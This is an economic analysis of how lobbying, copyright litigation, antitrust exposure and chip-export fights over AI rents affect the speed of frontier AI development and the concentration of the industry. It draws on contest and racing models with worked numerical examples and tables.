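Contest theory suggests that fairer fights can be more expensive. Suppose a worker and an employer are fighting over $10,000 and *d* is 1. If the worker would win 10 percent of the time at equal spending, the two sides spend $1,800 in total. If AI raises that chance to 30 percent, they spend $4,200. The worker is much better off, but total spending more than doubles, so we can't tell from a rise in legal spending alone whether AI has made things worse.

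The benefit is larger if employers start to obey the law because workers can now enforce it. Glode and Ordoñez count spending on defence as waste, as Tullock did with locks, but a defence can still save more than it costs. In the square-root case, a defence that halves *t* from 0.4 to 0.2 raises output as long as it takes up less than about 13 percent of each firm's resources.

### How the share could change

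The narrow share would probably stay small even if AI made taking much more productive. The $445 million now spent on these fights is about 0.45 percent of American AI revenue. If revenue roughly measures the industry's resources, *t* is about 0.07 in the square-root case. Doubling *t* would raise the share to 1.8 percent, and *t* would have to rise almost fivefold for the share to reach 10 percent. The square-root form is only a convenient assumption, but these fights would have to change a great deal to cause waste comparable to that from research.

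Whether lobbying has recently grown faster than the gains from AI depends on how those gains are measured. The three companies' lobbying rose 61 percent. AI revenue grew faster, more than doubling between 2025 and 2026 by some measures, but users' surplus grew more slowly, averaging about 37 percent a year from 2024.

The wide share is rising quickly. Under the same assumptions, it was about 4 percent in 2025, when the two labs' research cost about $23 billion and users' surplus was perhaps $133 billion. It reached 10 percent in 2026 because research spending tripled. If research spending tripled again in 2027 and users' surplus grew by another 37 percent, the share would be about 21 percent. Investors could not fund many more years of such growth in research spending.

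AI could also raise the wide share by making rivals' products easier to copy. Glode and Ordoñez count copying as a form of taking, although customers gain from cheap copies. If research spending grew only as fast as users' surplus, and the same fraction of that spending was wasted, the wide share would stay near 10 percent even if every lawsuit cost twice as much.

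## Judging whether these fights speed up or slow down frontier development

Fights over rents probably speed up frontier development on balance, even though they waste far less than research does. They take too little money away from labs to slow development much. Better-protected profits give labs more reason to hurry, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down. Nobody has measured these effects directly, so we can only estimate their sizes from rough calculations and economic models.

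### Money taken away from research

Political, legal and licensing fights cost about $445 million a year, and labs pay only part of that. Even if labs paid all of it and would otherwise have spent the money on research, it would equal only 0.6 percent of the roughly $70 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research in a year. The share is smaller still for the largest technology companies. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The $5.9 million it spent on federal lobbying that quarter was less than a hundredth of a percent of its revenue.

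Transfers matter here too, because money a lab pays to authors can't go to research. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is about 9 percent of the $16 billion it may spend on computing for training in 2026. But Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, and a lab that can raise money has reason to fund any research it expects to pay off, whatever it owes from old lawsuits. Gerut reports that billions of dollars in settlements reduced Meta's profit, yet its capital spending nearly doubled from a year earlier. Settlements are more likely to slow down a small lab that can't find new investors.

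Lawsuits also take up the time of founders and senior researchers, which is harder to replace than money. This lost time doesn't appear in any accounts, so the slowdown is probably somewhat larger than an estimate based on the budgets.

### When a racing lab would accept another month of delay

Gan models how the prize affects the speed of development. In the model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and each lab uses half of its computing for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all three. Slowing down gives safety research more time to make later models less dangerous, but the labs also spend more months with each dangerous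 model.

Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The baseline probability is 75 percent, so *H* is 1.39. If an extra month of delay by all three labs lowered *H* by 0.083 (which Gan writes as 8.3 percent), the probability would fall to about 73 percent.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the hazard saved, measured in this way, exceeds

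*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The terms are:

- *N* is the number of labs, here 3.
- *r* is the discount rate, or what a lab loses by getting its money a month later. It is 0.25 percent.
- κ is the decisiveness of the race. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month improves the odds by about 8 percent and a year multiplies them by 2.5.
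- π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. If Π is the value of winning commercial leadership and *B* is what each lab is worth without it, π is Π/(Π + *NB*). In the baseline Π is three times *B*, so π is 0.5.

Suppose *B* is $100 billion and the prize, Π, is $300 billion. Each of three equal labs has a one-third chance of winning the prize, so it expects $200 billion if there is no catastrophe. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion, and getting the $200 billion a month sooner is worth another $0.5 billion. The total gain is $5.5 billion, or 2.75 percent of the $200 billion.

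Waiting also reduces the hazard, but a lab that waits alone reduces it by only a third as much as all three would together. So it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would save at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

If a common rule makes all three labs wait, none loses ground to the others, and all of the hazard saving counts. The only cost to the labs as a group is getting their money later, so they should accept any month of delay that saves more than 0.25 percent, while the racing lab requires a saving 33 times as large.

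| Scenario | Computing used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race twice as decisive (κ doubled) | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race half as decisive (κ halved) | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
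| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving κ adds more than 11 months to the takeoff period, while doubling it saves only 3.4. With Gan's numbers, a lab that uses a share *x* of its computing for research finishes after *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)

Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of computing delays the finish only from month 18 to month 22.1. The delay is small because quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its pace, and because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips. Labs can't raise the share above 95 percent, because safety research takes the other 5. By the same formula, if the money lost to rent fights left labs with 0.6 percent less computing for research throughout the period, they would finish about a day later.

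### Which fights make winning worth more

Gan's model doesn't include lobbying or lawsuits, so connecting them to π and κ is an inference. The clearest case is a law that raises Π by protecting whichever lab is ahead, for example by giving it a long exclusive contract or making it hard for others to get a developer licence. If Π were 10 percent larger, the hurdle would rise from 8.3 to about 8.6 percent. Interpolation between Gan's results suggests that labs would then finish about a month earlier, so a modest change in the prize matters far more than all the money spent fighting over it. If Π tripled, π would rise to 0.75 and labs would race at the maximum speed.

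Other rules affect κ. If the first lab to pass a government test could sign up every agency for ten years, a short lead would be worth much more. A rule that made it easy for customers to move their data to another supplier would make a short lead worth less.

Fights over open-weight models may matter for the same reason. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases come later and are less complete, and they also help foreign rivals. Still, a law against open releases would make it easier for a lab to keep its lead, which in the model gives it a reason to go faster.

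A fee that all labs pay need not change their speed at all, but it depends on how the fee is charged. With the same $100 billion and $300 billion as before:

| Fee | π | Hurdle | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of everything each lab earns | 0.50 | 8.3% | None |
| $10 billion from each lab, win or lose | 0.53 | 8.6% | About a month faster |
| 10% of the winner's prize only | 0.47 | 7.9% | About a month slower |

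A flat fee speeds up the race because it leaves a losing lab with less to protect by being careful. Copyright licences that charge a percentage of revenue are closest to the first case. A settlement for past copying, such as Anthropic's, is a fixed sum that the lab owes however fast it works. It could act like a flat fee, but Anthropic's $1.5 billion is tiny compared with what the labs expect to win.

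### How much of this depends on Gan's assumptions

Gan did not measure κ but chose it to fit the assumption that racing labs use half of their computing for research. At that speed, another month of delay would save 8.3 percent, but discounting and the hazard that each lab ignores explain a hurdle of only 0.75 percent. Gan set κ so that the contest would account for the other 7.5 percentage points. The finding that the contest accounts for about 94 percent of the gap between the two hurdles therefore largely follows from that choice. The method also can't separate κ from π, because a small prize in a decisive race gives the same result as a large prize in a less decisive one.

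Racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 75 percent, or by 69 points. Gan attributes this increase to two causes: arriving early helps a lab win the contest, and each lab ignores some of the harm its own speed does. The contest's share of the increase depends on which cause Gan removes first. If arriving early no longer helps a lab win, the chance falls to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent. If labs first start to count all of the harm, the chance falls to 33 percent, and the contest explains only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. Both orders are legitimate because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to give up the same advantage as a lab that counts all of it.

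The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate from data. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the contest's share is 69 percent in the first order and 20 percent in the second. The average falls to 44 percent, so ignored harm becomes the larger cause.

At still lower levels of danger, the contest for rents has little effect on speed. Below about 11.8 percent, labs would use more than half of their computing for research even without a prize for arriving early. Since they can't use more than 95 percent, the contest could shorten the takeoff period by at most 3.4 months. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous than AI in general.

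Waiting also has to make AI safer. If safety research made no progress, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The 69 months are also hard to take literally because income from customers doesn't affect the labs' choices in the model, and because each lab picks one research share and keeps it, so it can't respond when a rival pulls ahead. The model is most useful for showing whether a change in the prize speeds up or slows down development, and less useful for estimating by how many months.

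### Doubt over data and liability

Legal uncertainty can lead a lab to delay a training run or to rush it. Suppose a run would earn $1 billion if it started now. If the lab first waited six months for a court to decide whether it could use certain data, the run would earn $900 million if the lab won, or $500 million if it lost and had to train on less data. With a 30 percent chance of losing, waiting is worth an average of 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 500, or $780 million. Starting now is worth $1 billion minus 30 percent of any damages, so the lab should wait only if damages would exceed about $730 million.

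Now suppose the threat is a new law that exempts models already trained. A lab that starts now keeps the full $1 billion, so it gains $220 million by not waiting. Legal uncertainty therefore tends to delay work when the law punishes past conduct, as copyright law does, and to speed it up when a new rule will apply only to later models.

So far, labs don't seem to be waiting for lawsuits to be resolved before they expand. OpenAI roughly tripled its computing budget for 2026 while the New York Times case was still undecided. The budget might have grown even faster without the lawsuit, but any slowdown must have been small compared with that growth.

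### Rules postponed by lobbying

If lobbying blocks a rule that would have slowed every lab, development goes faster. Some of the companies' lobbying seems to have this aim. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes AI companies' efforts to limit regulation and to influence rules on data centres and the control of advanced models. POGO links the third-quarter rise in AI companies' lobbying to criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter rules.

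In Gan's model, a rule that delayed every lab by up to a year would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. If lobbying made such a rule 5 percentage points less likely, the takeoff period would end 18 days sooner on average, and the chance of catastrophe would rise by 1.4 points. Lowering the rule's chances by even 0.3 points would outweigh the day of research lost to the fights.

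But nobody knows whether lobbying has had even that much effect. Anthropic has paid for campaigns supporting stronger rules, and President Trump has his own reasons for opposing such rules. Most AI bills would also do little to slow development. Complying with a law requiring a company to publish its safety policy could take a few lawyers some weeks and leave the training schedule unchanged.

### When two rivals can stop together

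Labs might also slow down without a law. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing, and it ends both firms' profits. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by the time the hazard has risen to match the percentage gain in profit from edging ahead of an equal rival. At that point a firm can safely stop first, because its rival will see it stop and want to stop too.

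Firms may stop later when a lead wins them more of the market. In one of their examples, the latest stopping time is ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]/*k*, where β is how fast better technology raises profit directly, γ is how strongly a lead raises a firm's market share, and the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate *k*. If time is in years, β is 0.3, λ₀ is 0.2 and *k* is 0.4, doubling γ from 1 to 2 moves the latest stopping time from 3.5 to 4.7 years. This model differs from Gan's in almost every detail, but in both, a more decisive contest leads to more development.

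Stopping is harder if news travels slowly or if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh's example of this has a technology so dangerous that a disaster arrives after a year of development on average. If both firms are sure that the other is willing to stop, they can get stuck in an endless race only when news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive. But suppose each sees only an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop:

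| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | What two willing firms do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | They may both stop at once, or both race forever |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | They always race forever |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so an endless race becomes less likely |

Better information about a rival can therefore make firms less likely to stop before it makes them more likely to. Fast news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival responds sooner, but it also means a firm loses little by continuing until its rival has stopped. When news travels at a middling speed, each firm prefers to let the other stop first, so neither does. Even with instant news, the chance that two willing firms never stop could be as high as 30 percent in this example. More trust between the firms would help at any speed of news.

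A real lab could pause and start again instead of stopping for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this in a model where safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, and 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Whether the firms race or keep pace with safety research depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they can't sustain a slow pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome can last.

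With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Suppose a new law lets the leader take more business from its rival, which raises both α and β by 1. (This application to rent fights is an inference.) The lower limit stays at 0.5, because the firms gain no more than before from advancing together. The upper limit rises to 1.5. With the larger prize, the firms can therefore still hold back together, but they can also get stuck in a race at levels of danger that would previously have made them slow down.

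It also makes secrecy more harmful. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out. With the danger held constant at 0.9, the longest delay at which the firms can still sustain a slow pace falls by about two thirds when α and β each rise by 1. A firm that cheats gets the same head start as before, but can use it to take more of its rival's business.

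### The antitrust suit and the request for a waiver

Labs that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow development together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules.

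Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Officials were hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, head of one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the companies' sincerity. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei requested in his essay.

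Critics suspect that the companies want to protect their profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a way to hold safety talks. Gan's model gives this suspicion some support. Its common rule is the speed that maximises the labs' combined payoff, and the model leaves out what users would lose by waiting years for better models. But it also leaves out what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to go slower than the labs would choose. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

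Companies may not need a new antitrust exemption for much of this work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law offers several ways to cooperate on safety, with different amounts of protection and oversight. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

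The suit did not stop companies from discussing safety. Eleven days after the subscribers filed it, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to regular meetings on safety standards. The accord does not limit the speed of AI development. This omission fits the idea that the law mainly deters agreements about speed, though the companies may have left speed out because they could not agree on it or because the president opposed a slowdown.

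Damages alone probably wouldn't deter a lab that took the danger seriously. Suppose 50 million subscribers each lost $24. American antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $3.6 billion. If a slowdown lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, it would be worth about $15 billion to the owners of a lab valued at $1.5 trillion. But a court could also forbid the agreement, and executives can face prosecution for some kinds of collusion. Fear of lawsuits may also make labs say less about their plans, leaving each less sure what its rivals are doing.

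Antitrust law could have a large effect because a lab achieves little by slowing down alone. In Gan's baseline, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others only reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule for all labs. If antitrust law lowered the chance of an agreed 12-month delay by 10 percentage points, labs would finish about five weeks sooner on average. The lost delay is smaller if the agreement would have collapsed anyway, since each lab could gain by secretly speeding up. If the danger is too low for labs to want to slow down, an antitrust waiver would not change their speed.

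### Fights over chip exports

If Nvidia's lobbying wins it permission to sell more chips to China, Chinese labs can develop faster, but American labs may get fewer chips because manufacturers can't expand production quickly. The $50 billion of sales that Nvidia was reportedly losing is about 11 percent of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate. If those sales left American labs with 11 percent less computing for research, Gan's formula implies that their takeoff period would last about three weeks longer. This estimate is probably too high, since Nvidia might have sold China less advanced chips or found extra capacity.

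Tighter controls would have the opposite effects, at least at first. American labs would get more chips, and Chinese labs would fall further behind unless Chinese chipmakers made up the shortfall. A larger lead might let American labs slow down without losing it. They could also use the extra chips to race one another, and a US government that wanted to keep the lead might oppose any pause. Gan's model leaves out foreign competition, so it can't show which of these responses is more likely.

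Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their models could also describe competition between the United States and China. If so, trust and the ability to see what the other side is doing matter more than how many chips each side has. A fight over exports could reduce both trust and visibility, for example if buyers start hiding where their chips are.

### Signs and sizes of the effects

The sizes in this table come from the calculations above. The ones given in days, weeks or months use Gan's baseline, which includes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so they are better for comparing channels than for predicting dates.

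| Channel | Likely effect on speed | Rough size | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken away from research | Slower | About a day | Good evidence that the sums are small; none on managers' time |
| A better-protected prize | Faster | About a month if the prize grows by 10% | Two kinds of model agree on the direction; the size depends on assumed danger |
| Fees that all labs pay | None, faster or slower | Up to about a month either way for a 10% fee | Inference from Gan's formula |
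| Doubt over data and liability | Slower if the law punishes past conduct; faster if it exempts existing models | Unknown, but no visible delay so far | Weak |
| Rules postponed by lobbying | Faster | 18 days if a 12-month delay becomes 5 points less likely | Companies' aims are fairly clear; their influence is not |
| Antitrust exposure | Faster | Five weeks if an agreed 12-month delay becomes 10 points less likely | The legal risk is real; nobody knows whether labs would otherwise agree |
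| More chip exports to China | Slower in the United States, faster in China | Up to three weeks for American labs | Weak; the effect on rivalry could be larger |

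## Judging whether these fights concentrate the industry

Fights over AI rents have probably done little so far to reduce the number of frontier labs but are a heavy burden on smaller companies. Laws that could still pass are a greater danger, because a demanding developer licence or a ban on open-weight models could remove competitors that now hold prices down. Whether this would also slow the race depends on which companies it removed.

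### Costs that do not grow with sales

A major lawsuit costs each side about $16 million a year, by the estimate above, and a small defendant needs nearly as much legal work as a large one. Regulation can also weigh more heavily on small firms. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act, Europe's main AI law, can cost up to €400,000 (about $450,000) for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Seventeen percent equals €400,000 only for a project costing about €2.4 million, so the percentage is a poor guide to what a frontier lab would pay.

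| Yearly cost | Lab with $67 billion in revenue | Company with $500 million | Start-up with $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side of a major lawsuit ($16 million) | 0.02% | 3.2% | 320% |
| Complying with a rule ($450,000) | 0.0007% | 0.09% | 9% |
| Content licence at 3% of revenue | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The largest company in the table is about the size of Anthropic at its latest quarterly rate.

A fixed cost doesn't change what it costs to serve one more customer, so it has little direct effect on prices. It raises prices indirectly, by limiting how many companies can stay in business. In a textbook market where *n* equal companies sell the same product and each decides how much to supply, each earns *S*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs, where *S* depends on the size of the market. If *S* is $10 billion and each company has fixed costs of $100 million a year, nine companies can cover their fixed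 costs. If a developer licence adds $300 million a year to each company's fixed costs, only four can, and the markup on each sale doubles.

The four survivors don't necessarily gain, because each now earns $400 million, which just covers its fixed costs. But a company that already employs safety staff and lawyers might meet the licence's conditions for $100 million and make a profit of $200 million a year.

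A limit on the number of licences would create a larger rent. If the government issued only four and compliance cost nothing, each holder would make $300 million a year after fixed costs. At a 10 percent return, a permanent licence would be worth $3 billion. Companies would then have reason to spend heavily to get one, as Krueger's importers did. If any company that passes a safety test can get a licence, there is no such rent to compete for, although an expensive test still keeps small companies out.

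### Gaining from a burden you share

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, studied a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more. Unlike a firm that tries to drive rivals out with very low prices, the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it gains even if its rivals survive. A compulsory product standard might also cost it almost nothing.

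The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Rearranged, Salop and Scheffman's condition is

Δ*M* / (1 + *e*/((1 − σ)*v*)) > Δ*C*

The left-hand side is the price increase. Here Δ*M* is the increase in the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit, Δ*C* is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy *e* percent less and the small firms supply *v* percent more.

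For example, let σ be 0.6, *e* be 1 and *v* be 2. A rule that adds $0.90 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by $0.40. If the rule costs the dominant firm $0.30 per unit, that firm gains $0.10 per unit. In a market of 100 units, it gains about $6, while customers pay about $40 more and the small firms lose about $20. Unless the rule does some good, society has a net loss of about $54.

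A licence fee that charges every firm the same amount per unit would fail this test, because the price would rise by less than the dominant firm's cost. The formula also doesn't cover fixed costs directly. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory concentrated on costs that vary with output, though Salop and Scheffman mention that higher average costs can push firms out or discourage new ones. Salop and Scheffman also suggest that research races can raise rivals' costs, which would make the labs' own research spending a possible barrier to entry.

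Exclusive content deals could work the same way. Suppose a newspaper archive is worth $20 million to each of three labs. The publisher could earn up to $60 million by selling to all of them, so a lab that wants the archive to itself has to pay more than that. It would do so only if keeping the archive from its rivals were worth over $40 million. News Corp has sold licences to both OpenAI and Meta, which suggests that exclusive access to its content was not worth the price.

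Settlements have a less obvious effect on concentration. A start-up that had pirated the same books as Anthropic could owe the same $1.5 billion, although authors have little reason to sue a company that can't pay. A newcomer can also avoid this liability by buying and scanning its books, because the judge in Anthropic's case ruled that training on books was legal. If each book costs $20 to buy and scan, the 482,460 books on the settlement list would cost less than $10 million.

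The New York ruling could change this. If developers needed a licence for every book, the same list would cost $2.4 billion at the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins negotiated. A bulk price would surely be lower, but it might still be more than most start-ups could raise. A ruling against OpenAI could therefore protect it from new competitors, even though the company is fighting to avoid one.

### Who has taken which side

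Small companies disagree about copyright. PayAuthors reports that Runway, which makes video models, joined Midjourney in backing OpenAI, while other AI start-ups backed the authors. A ruling against OpenAI would help a start-up that already pays for its data by raising its rivals' costs. Small companies can use this strategy too, so expensive copyright doesn't necessarily favour the largest labs.

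Lawmakers have also tried to spare small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models. The EU AI Act sets its highest fines at €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. Exemptions like these remove most of the disadvantage shown in the last column of the table above. However, they don't protect small developers from lawsuits, and a company just over the limit still competes with others a hundred times its size.

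Political spending is harder to interpret. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, whereas we might expect the leading labs' owners to support regulation if it mainly protected those labs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage rather than seeking new ones to keep competitors out.

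But a company may oppose a rule that would increase its market share. If the rule in the earlier example cost the dominant firm $0.50 per unit instead of $0.30, the firm would lose $0.10 on each unit and its rivals would lose about $0.50. All of them would lobby against the rule, but the industry would still become more concentrated if it passed. Leading the Future's plan for a single national rulebook could help small companies, which find it hardest to follow different rules in every state.

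Companies can also influence a rule after it passes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulators are especially likely to serve the industry, because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. An agency that relies on the leading labs to explain what a safe model looks like may write those labs' methods into its licence conditions. Such conditions could be sensible safety rules and also make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

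### Is AI a natural monopoly?

If AI were naturally heading for one or two suppliers, fights over rents would matter less, because the industry would become concentrated anyway. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could.

Korinek and Vipra see strong pressure toward concentration. Training a model is expensive but using it to answer one more question is cheap, so a large lab can spread its costs over more customers. The cost of computing for the largest training runs had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. A lab with better models can also use them to develop the next ones faster, which could make a small lead permanent. Agreements with cloud companies, such as Microsoft's exclusive supply of computing to OpenAI, could keep competitors out.

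Growing demand counteracts this. OpenAI's revenue rose about 3.5-fold in 2025, slightly less than the 4.1-fold growth in training costs. If sales and fixed costs kept growing at those rates in the textbook market above, the number of labs would take about three years to fall from four to three. Korinek and Vipra also present evidence of strong competition. In late 2024 the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, and xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

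Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the idea altogether. They argue that training costs are small compared with sales. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that OpenAI's models cost about $5 billion to run, against revenue of more than $10 billion. Prices have also fallen quickly. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its best model, and in August it charged $1.25 for a better one.

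That comparison looks weaker now, because it leaves out the experiments behind each model. By the estimate above, OpenAI spends about $53 billion a year on research, more than its annual revenue of about $40 billion at the latest quarterly rate. Cutting back would risk its place at the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about fast followers is stronger. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that others can now copy what DeepSeek did.

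They give two reasons why following the leader is cheap. First, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, though this makes a four-month-old model only about 30 percent cheaper to reproduce. Second, a slightly worse model needs much less computing. If doubling performance takes 1,000 times as much computing, a model that is 10 percent worse needs only about a third as much. Together, these effects cut the cost of following by three quarters.

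Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having more users gives a lab a lasting advantage. Labs now improve their models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on good engineering than on customers' conversations. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) are less sure, pointing out in *AI Safety and Competition* that an AI agent that has learned someone's habits is hard to replace. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes the familiar pattern of firms charging little at first and raising prices once customers find it hard to leave. Low prices today are therefore only weak evidence that prices will stay low.

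The market for models as a whole doesn't look like a natural monopoly, but it may have room for only a few labs at the very front. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's comparison of prices suggests that trailing open-weight models do much to limit what those labs can charge. A law against open-weight models would therefore concentrate the industry more than any lawsuit has so far.

Goldstein and Salib think governments should leave the model market alone for now. They argue that the prospect of a few months of high profits encourages labs to innovate, and that competitors then catch up and bring prices down. Their argument excludes chips and cloud computing, which they agree are more concentrated.

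### Why more labs may mean less safety

Competition usually benefits customers, but it could make a race toward a dangerous technology worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

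A simpler example shows how the number of labs affects this choice. Labs split a fixed pool of resources equally, and each spends a share *x* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the labs' total spending on speed. The chance of catastrophe, *c*, rises from 20 percent if the winner spent everything on safety to 40 percent if it spent everything on speed, so *c* = 0.2 + 0.2*x*. A safe win is worth $100 billion to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every lab $200 billion.

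A lab that spends slightly more on speed takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. The more rivals it has, the more there is to take. But if it wins, a catastrophe is more likely, and it would lose both the $100 billion prize and another $200 billion. With *n* labs, these effects balance when

100(1 − *c*)(*n* − 1)/*n* = 300 × 0.2*x*

| Labs | Share spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Average value of winning |
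|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 31% | $5.7 billion |
| 3 | 73% | 35% | −$3.6 billion |
| 4 | 80% | 36% | −$8.0 billion |
| 10 | 92% | 38% | −$15.4 billion |

Splitting the same resources among more labs moves money from safety to speed. With three or more labs, the expected value of winning is negative, but they race anyway. Each of three labs expects to lose $47 billion. If one quit, the other two would be slightly more careful, but it would still expect to lose $63 billion because a catastrophe would hurt it too. In a UChicago Harris summary (2026), Dziuda explains that labs race because other firms are racing, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

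The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also has a critical number of firms above which success has a negative expected value. More money for each firm always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe less likely because firms can afford more safety work, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely.

The critical number depends heavily on what the labs stand to lose. If a catastrophe cost each lab $100 billion instead of $200 billion in the simple example, winning would be worth at least $20 billion on average, however many labs took part. Where a departing lab's resources go also matters. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the pool of resources is fixed, so each lab has more when there are fewer labs. Gan also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them, but in Gan's model each new lab brings its own computing.

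### When only the strongest compete

Shutting out weaker companies may have no effect on the race if they would never have joined it. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a contest in which every team pays for research but only the winner gets the prize. Team *i*'s chance of winning is *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/(*b*ᵢ + *X*), where *x*ᵢ is its spending and *X* is all teams' total spending. The upper limit on that chance is *a*ᵢ, and *b*ᵢ measures how hard the problem is for the team. Each team tries to make its chance as high as possible without expecting to lose money.

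If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of research costs the team *c*ᵢ, the team breaks even when total spending reaches

ρᵢ = *a*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ

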